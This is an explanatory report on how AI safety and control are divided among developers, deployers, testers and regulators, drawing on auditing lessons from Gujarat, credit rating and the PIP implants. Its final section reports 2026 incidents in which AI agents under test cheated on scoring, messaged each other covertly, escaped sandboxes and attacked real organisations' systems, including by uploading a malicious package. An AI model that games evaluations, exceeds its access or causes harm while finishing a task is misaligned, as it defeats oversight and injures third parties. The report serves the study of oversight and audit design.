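# Who keeps AI safe and controllable: developers, testers, suppliers and regulators

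## The parties and what each can see and change

A small number of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Many other organisations use them. Software firms build them into products for banks, hospitals and government offices. The company that trains a model (the developer) initially shapes how it behaves. An organisation that uses the model in its own work (the deployer) decides what the model may access or change. Outside testers, public authorities, and suppliers of chips, computing and data also have a part in keeping these models safe and under human control.

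These parties have different information and different interests. The developer knows most about a model, because it holds the training data, the training records and the results of its own tests. A buyer has the developer's statements, a public report, and what it learns by trying the product. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. The developer also gains most from releasing the model. The paper calls this a structural conflict of interest, because the company competing on capability and speed also judges whether its own system is too risky to release.

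### Safety, controllability and assurance

Brundage and colleagues use "safety" to mean that an AI system works without causing significant harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Controllability is people's ability to direct, limit, correct and stop a system throughout its life. A system can have one without the other. An agent that pays every invoice correctly is behaving safely even if nobody at the bank knows how to stop it, and the bank may not notice that it lacks this control until something goes wrong.

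*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, treats control as several separate abilities. It covers whether people can observe a system's state, how control passes from one party to another and at what cost, how to handle uncertainty during the handover, and how to verify all of this. A stop button is only part of control, and it does little good if people can't see that the agent is going wrong.

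AI assurance means measuring an AI system, or the firm behind it, and telling others, with evidence, how far they can trust it. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government advisory body, split the task into an information problem, finding out whether the system deserves trust, and a communication problem, getting the evidence to people who can use it. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) takes its template from accountancy, where an assurance engagement needs three parties (the responsible firm, the practitioner and the user), a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. No amount of evidence can answer "Is this agent trustworthy?" because the question has no criteria, but a tester can settle whether the agent ever sends more than $10,000 without an employee's approval.

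### Evaluation, audit, certification and accreditation

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might give a payment agent 1,000 invented invoices and count how often it pays the wrong account. An audit checks a firm's claims and practices against a stated standard and ends in a reasoned conclusion. An auditor might read the bank's records to see whether two employees approve every change to a payment limit. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for showing that a product or organisation meets set requirements, the parties must fix those requirements before the audit starts.

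Certification is a tester's formal statement that a product, process or person meets a standard. When a firm makes the statement about its own product, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Neither gives the buyer a legal guarantee by itself.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes accreditation as an assessment of whether an organisation can test, inspect or certify competently, impartially and consistently. The UK's national accreditation service, UKAS, is developing accreditation for bodies that certify firms against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. The certificate covers how a firm manages its AI, so a bank could hold one and still run an agent with a serious fault.

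Who does the checking also matters. A developer that tests its own model is doing a first-party check, and so is a consultant who works under the developer's control. A bank that tests the model before buying it is doing a second-party check, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third-party check is done by an organisation that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, independence means freedom from another organisation's control or authority, while impartiality means freedom from bias or conflicts of interest. A tester can therefore be independent but not impartial if it wants to please the firm that will decide on its next contract.

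### A payment agent, from chip to bank

An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, so that it can act as well as write text. Banks already use agents. UOB, a Singaporean bank, has 30 internal bots that function as agents and help staff with identity checks, fraud detection and customer service, according to The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings*. The bank in the following example is invented. Its agent has more freedom than UOB's bots and pays suppliers on behalf of the bank's business customers.

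A chip maker sells processors to a cloud provider, which rents them to the developer. A data contractor hires people to write and grade examples of office work, including invoice handling. The developer trains a general model on those examples and much other data, then sells access to the model over the internet. A software integrator writes the agent's instructions and connects the model to the bank's invoice store and payment system. The integrator also sets the limits, allowing the agent to pay up to $10,000 alone and requiring it to ask an employee before paying more. A third-party tester examines some part of this arrangement. The bank then switches the agent on and gives it 20,000 invoices a day. A financial regulator supervises the bank.

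| Party | What it can observe | What it can change or stop | What it gains or loses from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its sales and hardware faults; little of what buyers run | Chip design; whom it sells to | Keeps a name for reliable hardware; loses sales if it turns buyers away |
| Cloud provider | Each account's use of computing, and signs of a break-in; the content of the work only as contract and technology allow | Can limit or suspend an account | Avoids blame for misuse; loses the revenue of any customer it suspends |
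| Data contractor | Its own examples, grading rules and disagreements among graders | Can correct or withdraw faulty examples | Keeps the developer's custom; pays for every extra check |
| Developer | Training data, training records, internal tests, and use of the model through its own service | Can retrain, restrict, delay or withdraw the model | Avoids claims and lost customers; loses sales while it tests |
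| Software integrator | The agent's instructions, tools, permissions and logs; the model only through its outputs | Can tighten limits, rebuild the stop control or choose another model | Wins repeat business; delivers later and at higher cost |
| Third-party tester | What the developer, integrator or bank agrees to show | Can report a fault or withhold a favourable conclusion; usually cannot stop anything | Builds a reputation; may lose access or the next contract |
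| Bank | Payments, complaints, logs and the occasions when staff overrule the agent | Can cut permissions, require human approval or switch the agent off | Avoids losses and penalties; pays for staff and slower processing |
| Regulator | What the law lets it demand from the bank; patterns across several banks | Can order the bank to restrict the agent; may have no power over the developer | Avoids a public failure; spends scarce staff time and hears complaints about delay |

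No single party can both trace a fault to its origin in training and block the payment that results from it. The developer can inspect the training but not the bank's settings. The bank can refuse a transfer immediately, even though it knows almost nothing about the model behind it. *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, in the National Law Review, reports that several American banks restricted agents that customers had brought from outside in October 2026. JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup barred such agents from logging in to accounts with customers' passwords. A bank that bars its own agent also loses the useful work that agent does.

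Finer control costs money in staff time. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account when a customer's agent starts the payment, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*. If the invented bank applied that rule to all 20,000 invoices, at thirty seconds each, its staff would spend about 167 hours a day on approvals.

### Why a test of the model is not enough

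Suppose the tester examines only the developer's model. In a simulated bank, the model handles 1,000 payment tasks, respects the limit every time and stops on command. This finding may be accurate for the model, but it does not show that people can control the agent at the real bank, because the integrator has since added parts that the tester never saw.

The payment tool might apply the $10,000 limit to each transfer but not to the total, so a $45,000 invoice goes out as five payments of $9,000. The stop button might halt the model but leave 600 transfers in the payment system's queue, which then go out as normal. An alert might reach an employee only after the money has left. A test of the model alone would miss all three problems. The split invoice is the kind of case Galletti (2026) warns about in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*. An agent that takes an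 unexpected step towards its assigned goal can create weaknesses that are hard to spot at the time and can compound as it keeps working. Cao (2026) concludes in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions* that a bank has to consider more than an agent's capability. It also has to settle how much to delegate, what an error would cost and who can step in.

Test results go out of date, too. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warned in October 2026 that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. Brundage and colleagues note that developers often update their systems without giving outside testers a chance to re-examine them. Participants in a 2024 workshop, summarised in Partnership on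 AI's *AI Safety in Practice*, wanted integrators to keep retesting for this reason.

### Why a check on the bank is not enough either

Suppose the bank inspects everything on its own side and finds the limits, the queue and the alerts in order, but the data contractor had told its graders to reward any task finished before the deadline. From those grades, the model learned to occasionally pay an invoice that is nearly due even when the supplier's account number does not match the bank's list. A fraudster could exploit this with a forged invoice.

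Suppose this happens once in 10,000 invoices, and the bank tests the agent on 5,000 old ones. The chance that the habit never shows is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 61 percent. The bank would need to test roughly 30,000 invoices for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. In use, at 20,000 invoices a day, it would happen about twice a day. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the old invoices resemble the new ones. If the old files contain no forged invoices close to their due date, a bigger sample will not help.

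Even when the bank catches a wrong payment, it has to guess at the cause. Tracing the cause would require the kind of material that Brundage and colleagues list for auditors: documents on training, saved copies of the model from earlier stages, internal test results, incident reports and interviews with staff. The developer holds most of this, and the contractor holds the grading rules. Every other bank that uses the same model may also have the same fault. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider an audit of a downstream company fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. They do not think auditing the model is sufficient, so they also want checks of particular uses. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that some dangers arise even earlier, during development, before any customer uses the model. EU law also distinguishes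 between models and uses, with separate rules for powerful general-purpose models and for high-risk uses.

### Three incentive problems

Checks at both ends would be easy to arrange if everyone along the chain wanted them, but they may not, and hidden information is one reason. A careful developer spends more on safety, while a careless one can make the same claims for less. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will not pay extra for care, so the careful firm loses business. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues expect it in frontier AI unless outsiders can verify the claims. Publishing everything would be a poor solution because some details would help thieves and attackers. The UK government found that firms withhold information from auditors for various reasons: commercial secrecy, hurry to deliver, ignorance of their own risks, and fear that sharing too much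 would weaken their security.

Harm also falls on outsiders. In a hypothetical case, one more month of testing would cost the developer $20 million in delayed sales and prevent $50 million of expected losses among banks and their customers. If the developer would have to pay only $5 million of those losses, it gains $15 million by skipping the month, and everyone else is $45 million worse off. Contracts can also shift losses onto customers. Wells Fargo's terms from November 2026 treat every payment that a customer's AI agent starts as authorised by the customer, National Law Review reports. Six banks that published joint principles in September 2026 complained of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

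Making the responsible firm pay for harm works only if someone can identify the firm and the firm can afford the bill. Kierans and colleagues point to American nuclear power, where a 1957 law caps an operator's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, even though the damage could exceed that amount.

The remaining problem is competitive pressure to release early. A developer might gladly wait another month if its rivals did the same, but fear losing customers if it waits alone. It may then press its safety staff to test less or sign off early. Voluntary audits can add to the pressure, because the firms that agree to them take on a burden that the others avoid. Brundage and colleagues suggest that competition could help if buyers were able to compare trustworthy audit results, because more careful developers would then win contracts. Deployers face competitive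 pressure too. PYMNTS reports that the Financial Stability Board, while asking banks for more oversight, also counted reduced competitiveness among the risks of not adopting AI.

### Five questions for any arrangement

An outside tester can reduce the problem of hidden information, and may ease the other two problems if its findings have consequences. How much it achieves depends on the terms it works under, which can be identified by asking five questions.

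1. Who pays the tester? Evaluators today depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, according to Brundage and colleagues. A tester in that position can be honest, but honesty may cost it the next job.
2. Who chooses the tester? A firm with a free choice can look for a lenient one. The bank might choose a stricter tester than the developer would, though it too may want the agent running by the end of the quarter.
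3. What may the tester see? With access to the model alone it will miss the split invoice, and with access to the bank alone it will probably miss the habit from training.
4. What may the tester publish? Developers can often influence the timing, scope and publication of a test that uses private information. A finding that stays with the developer does not warn the bank, while a finding published in full may teach a fraudster which invoices to forge.
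5. What follows from failure? Somebody may have a duty to repair the agent, delay it or withdraw it, or the report may simply go into a file. The question also applies to a tester that passes an agent it should have failed, which may lose its accreditation or may lose nothing.

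## When the inspected firm pays the inspector: evidence from other industries

In most industries, a company that needs an outside inspection chooses and pays the inspector. This gives the inspector a reason to please the company, but it is hard to tell how often inspectors give in, because the only way to check a report that a factory is clean is to measure again. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) re-measured pollution at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They also changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half of the factories, to see whether the reports would change.

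### The old system in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual environmental audit. Each factory hires a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons. They measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, then report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The court had foreseen the conflict of interest and added safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

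Audit prices were a sign that the safeguards were not working. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800 at the time). Factories that reported a payment had paid 24,000 on average, and both auditors and factory managers said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished and lost. It had complained that the regulator never followed them up.

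### What the researchers changed

The study covered all 473 factories that appeared to fall under this audit rule in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The experiment ran for the 2009 and 2010 audit years.

Under the new system, each factory had to accept an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool whatever the report said, which was enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, at the same spot in the factory, and without warning.

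In the second year, the researchers tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system. The auditors there did not know this would happen, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both sets of rules.

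### What happened to the reports and the pollution

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 93 percent of the factories met the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot from boilers, but the back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the back-check readings. If factories had really cleaned up just enough to comply, the back-check readings would have clustered there too. Some factories were much cleaner than their auditors reported, perhaps because it was cheaper to invent an unremarkable number than to take a measurement.

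Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of readings under the old system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent, but did not end false reporting. At the treatment factories, 39 percent of particulate readings still fell in the narrow band under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the back-checks.

Some audit firms, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, worked under the old and new rules at the same time. They reported more violations at the factories under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new rules had simply attracted more honest auditors.

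The treatment factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). The improvement was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. Capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

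The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones. Factories just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 percent of their cases, compared with over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that two years may be too short a test, since the back-checkers could eventually collude with the auditors.

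The design cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment at a higher fee, back-checks and pay for accuracy, because the researchers had too few factories to test each change alone and introduced them as a package. Reported pollution at the treatment factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the others, at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which hints that this change had an effect. But every treatment factory got it at the same moment, so something else that happened then could explain the jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a back-check at one of their factories.

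### When does a lenient report pay?

A small model helps to show why the parts might need each other. Suppose an auditor has found a violation and is deciding whether to report it. Let Δp be the increase in the chance that the client hires the auditor again if the report is lenient, and V the profit from those future contracts. Let q be the chance that somebody discovers the false report, and F the penalty, including any work the auditor loses as a result. A lenient report pays when

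Δp × V > q × F

In an invented example, a client rehires a lenient auditor 90 percent of the time and a strict one 40 percent of the time, so Δp is 0.5. Future contracts are worth $100,000. Leniency has a 2 percent chance of being discovered, which would cost the auditor $200,000. Leniency therefore brings in an expected $50,000 and costs an expected $4,000, so an auditor would need strong principles to report a violation.

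| Arrangement | Expected gain from leniency | Expected loss from leniency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses the auditor | 0.5 × $100,000 = $50,000 | 2% × $200,000 = $4,000 | Leniency pays |
| Random assignment only | $0 from rehiring | $4,000 | Honesty pays, unless the client offers a bribe above $4,000 |
| Back-checks only, raising discovery to 20% | $50,000 | 20% × $200,000 = $40,000 | Leniency still pays |
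| Back-checks, plus $60,000 in accuracy bonuses that a caught auditor loses | $50,000 | 20% × $260,000 = $52,000 | Honesty pays, narrowly |
| Random assignment and back-checks | $0 from rehiring | $40,000 | Honesty pays, unless the client offers a bribe above $40,000 |

When auditors are assigned to firms at random, a reputation for leniency no longer wins them clients, but an auditor whose work nobody checks is still cheap to bribe. Back-checks raise the price of a bribe, but without random assignment, the risk of being caught may not outweigh the income from a loyal client.

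The inequality does not include the money an auditor saves by skipping the work. If a proper audit costs $20,000, a randomly assigned auditor with a 2 percent risk of discovery does better by inventing the readings, even without a client to please. If the client still chose the auditor, adding this saving to the gain would also make leniency profitable again under back-checks and bonuses. With random assignment and back-checks together, the expected loss of $40,000 exceeds the saving.

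Central payment means a client can't withhold the fee until it likes the report. A higher fee does little by itself, because an unwatched auditor can take the extra money and still invent the numbers, as Duflo and colleagues point out. Once auditors' work is checked, better pay may help, since they have more to lose by being struck off.

### Credit rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a debt is to be repaid, with AAA as the safest grade. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. The policy analyst Keller Scholl writes that if an agency's analyst thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the bank would take it to a more lenient agency. Scholl's opinion article, *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues against plans for government-licensed AI verifiers.

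A rating agency could lose its current contract, while an auditor in Gujarat risked losing next year's, so the agency's gain from leniency was larger and more certain. Scholl estimates that penalties took about a decade to arrive and adds that they never threatened the agencies' survival. To a firm that discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a $200,000 penalty due in ten years is equivalent to about $77,000 today. With a 2 percent chance of discovery, the expected loss in the invented example falls from $4,000 to about $1,500.

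Scholl offers no data on the agencies, but two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite point in the same direction. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's surveillance team judged bundled debts more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades, so at least some people at the agency seem to have known that some ratings were too high. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the model predicts for a larger V. Neither study shows how much of the crisis came from the payment system, and agencies can also make honest mistakes when they judge loans.

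The reforms that followed mostly left the choice of agency with the client. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings up front. This makes it more expensive for a bank to walk away from a disappointing rating, but the agency still wants the bank's next deal. Accounting had already had a similar debate. A 2002 American law created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, also argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed.

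Reputation gives raters and auditors some reason to be honest even without such rules, since a rating or an audit is worthless if nobody believes it. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, lost its clients after Enron collapsed. But Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain. The accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000. Duflo and colleagues expect reputation to work better where there are only a few auditors, but they conclude from recent American history that it is not reliable enough without a regulator.

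### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly half a million defective breast implants between 2001 and 2010, according to W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026). EU law required approval from a notified body, a certifier nominated by a member state. PIP appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

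The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, sets out what happened next. TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997, renewed the approval three times and certified the implant's design in 2004 and 2009. From October 2002, PIP used a silicone gel other than Nusil, the brand in its approved design. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later, which left TÜV as the obvious firm to sue.

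The strongest evidence against TÜV came from PIP's purchasing records. PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV's auditors acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department when they visited in November 2004.

TÜV argued that its job was to audit periodically and check samples, and that it had no duty to compare gel purchases with production unless it had grounds for suspicion. The comparison would have been complicated because PIP bought many materials for many products. TÜV also cited an official French report according to which PIP's implants ruptured no more often than other makers' between 2002 and 2007.

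A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, claimed €40,000 from the certifier TÜV. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) that a certifier ("notified body") has no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. If there is evidence that a device may not comply, however, the certifier must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court said certification exists to protect patients, but left the conditions for claiming damages from the certifier to national law.

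Under this standard, a certifier must act on warning signs but has no general duty to open the files where it might find them. This gap mattered less in the French case because TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department. The Cour de cassation called the mismatch between gel and implants an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. It still overturned part of the judgment against TÜV, because the lower court had held the certifier's failures responsible for PIP's use of the European safety mark from April 2001, although the fraud began only in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004.

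French courts took years to reach this position. A commercial court in Toulon found against TÜV in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), which held TÜV liable for part of the period and awarded patients provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV maintained throughout that it could not have detected the fraud.

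In January 2026 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women final compensation of between €6,000 and €47,000 each, according to the news agency EFE, so the total is between about €2.2 million and €17.4 million. The order came 21 years after the audit at which TÜV should have noticed the missing gel. More rulings will follow, and the victims' lawyer once estimated that the bill could reach €6 billion, assuming €15,000 for each of 400,000 women.

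The PIP case only partly supports the lesson from Gujarat. PIP chose its own certifier, but the rulings concern a lack of vigilance, not whether TÜV went easy on a client to keep the contract. A randomly assigned certifier that worked the same way could have missed the fraud too. The commercial court that first heard the case behind the Cour de cassation's 2023 ruling found that TÜV had announced its visits and had never taken an implant from the production line for analysis. Gujarat's auditors also scheduled their visits, which gave factories time to switch on their cleaning equipment, but the back-checkers came unannounced. An unannounced visit to PIP, with a laboratory test of a few finished implants, might have exposed the gel years earlier.

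### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Pollution readings are unusually easy to double-check. The legal limit is a number, such as 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre, and a second team can test the same chimney ten days later with the same kind of equipment. Silicone gel is also easy to compare with the approved formula.

A second tester can check some claims about AI in this way, such as whether a payment agent ever sends more than $10,000 without approval, or whether its stop button also cancels transfers already in the queue. But there is no agreed unit for how much a model would help someone plan an attack, or for how likely it is to behave differently when nobody is watching. Two competent testers may honestly disagree about such risks, which makes it hard to prove that a lenient report was dishonest. Suppose a second tester re-examines 20 percent of reports but can expose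 only one in ten of the lenient ones it re-examines. The chance of discovery is then 2 percent, the same as in the invented example before any back-checks, and the expected loss is again $4,000.

Re-testing a frontier model can also be slow and expensive, because the tester may need confidential material and months of experience with the developer's systems. Brundage and colleagues think that the most demanding kind of audit, in which the auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer, is not yet feasible. And developers often update their systems, so a back-checker who arrives ten days later might test a different product unless the developer has kept a copy of the version the first tester saw.

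Random assignment is harder with few qualified testers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the experiment's first year, and each visit took them only a day. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year for financial audits, where auditors need time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments might also suit AI developers. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accountants, and call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

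Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator was already willing to punish the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten. A developer that volunteers for an audit may face no comparable penalty, and could release the model despite an honest but unfavourable report.

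## The testing accidents of 2026: when responsibilities were unclear

In 2026, several tests of AI models caused damage themselves, whereas a careless audit in Gujarat only left existing pollution in place. These were cybersecurity tests, in which a tester asks a model to break into a practice target. The models broke into systems belonging to organisations that had no part in the tests.

Testers usually run these exercises in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. They also switch off some of the released product's safeguards to see what the model could do without them. Everyone else's protection then depends mostly on the sandbox. After its own accident, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, repeated the test and found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions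 (*OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

The table lists two testers besides OpenAI. Irregular is a contractor in Tel Aviv that builds test environments for AI developers, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models.

| Whose models | Who ran the environment | How the models reached the internet | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
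| OpenAI (the attack on Hugging Face) | OpenAI | Agents got past OpenAI's controls | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Irregular | An open connection, left by mistake | 30 July; a further case in September |
| OpenAI (a separate case) | Irregular | The same mistake | Early August |
| Meta | Irregular | The same mistake | Early August |
| Google | Irregular | The same mistake | September |
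| Anthropic (a separate case) | AISI | AISI gave access deliberately | 4 August |

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff later pieced together more than 17,000 recorded events.

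The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had set the test, run the sandbox and taken responsibility for monitoring it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also used a customer's account on another online service and broke into a user's application on the cloud platform Modal. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did the rest.

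Some of the test's tasks were impossible, and the agents looked for ways to cheat. Accounts differ on why this led them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack as part of that effort.

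OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the test, but the staff on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders took the service offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

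The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says the agents hacked for two months without anyone realising. OpenAI's own timeline shows that some of its staff did notice, which is more awkward for the company. In early July, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand that agents were communicating, although responders had traced the messages to the test a week earlier.

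On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, 54 days after staff had seen agents on the internet. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face had detected the break-in and told the public before OpenAI knew about its own part in it.

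### Anthropic's tests at Irregular

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stopped its cyber tests and started searching its test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and contacted the three organisations. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

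Irregular built the exercises and the environment, and Anthropic wrote the instructions. In them, Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access. This was false because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Irregular had also given one fictional target a name that a real company was using, and Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where Claude could look.

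In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of customer or business data. In another run, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it in about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's passwords to get further into its systems. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

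Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring would have helped. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company watched some high-risk tests live but mostly reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. A reviewer who read 5,000 of the 141,006 records at random would have had about a one in five chance of seeing any of the six bad runs. A live monitor would have had plenty of time to notice them, because the runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

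Anthropic called its search proactive, but a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, said that the earliest known case dated from April and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it.

In September Anthropic published an assessment that added a fourth incident, a January break-in that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It also happened in an exercise built by Irregular. The first search had missed a batch of records, which staff found in August because they were collecting files for an outside group to read: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched some 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

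The September assessment also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July, the company had considered them closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude kept stating that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. Researchers later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the model's reasoning biased towards finishing the task. The newer account of the Opus 4.7 case also reports more harm, including bulk downloads of user data and deleted records.

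The cause helps determine who has to fix the problem. Irregular can close an open connection, but only the developer can retrain Claude. If everyone had accepted the July explanation, the developer would have had less reason to look for the part that only it could fix.

### One contractor, four developers

Irregular has about 35 employees and is one of few companies that specialise in this kind of test, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays a CNBC report. OpenAI, Meta and Google had also used its environments. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told all four developers about the breaches in late July and that the developers disclosed them separately, Google last.

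This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that it found the breaches and told Irregular. Both accounts could be true if Irregular then alerted its other clients. Meta did say it heard about its own case from Irregular.

The developers and the contractor also describe the mistake differently. Anthropic wrote of a misunderstanding between the two sides. A Meta spokesperson blamed the open connection on a "misconfiguration" by the tester, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*, which draws on the BBC. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company fixed this the same day. Anthropic's description suggests that the January break-in had the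 same cause, which would make the same-day fix less impressive.

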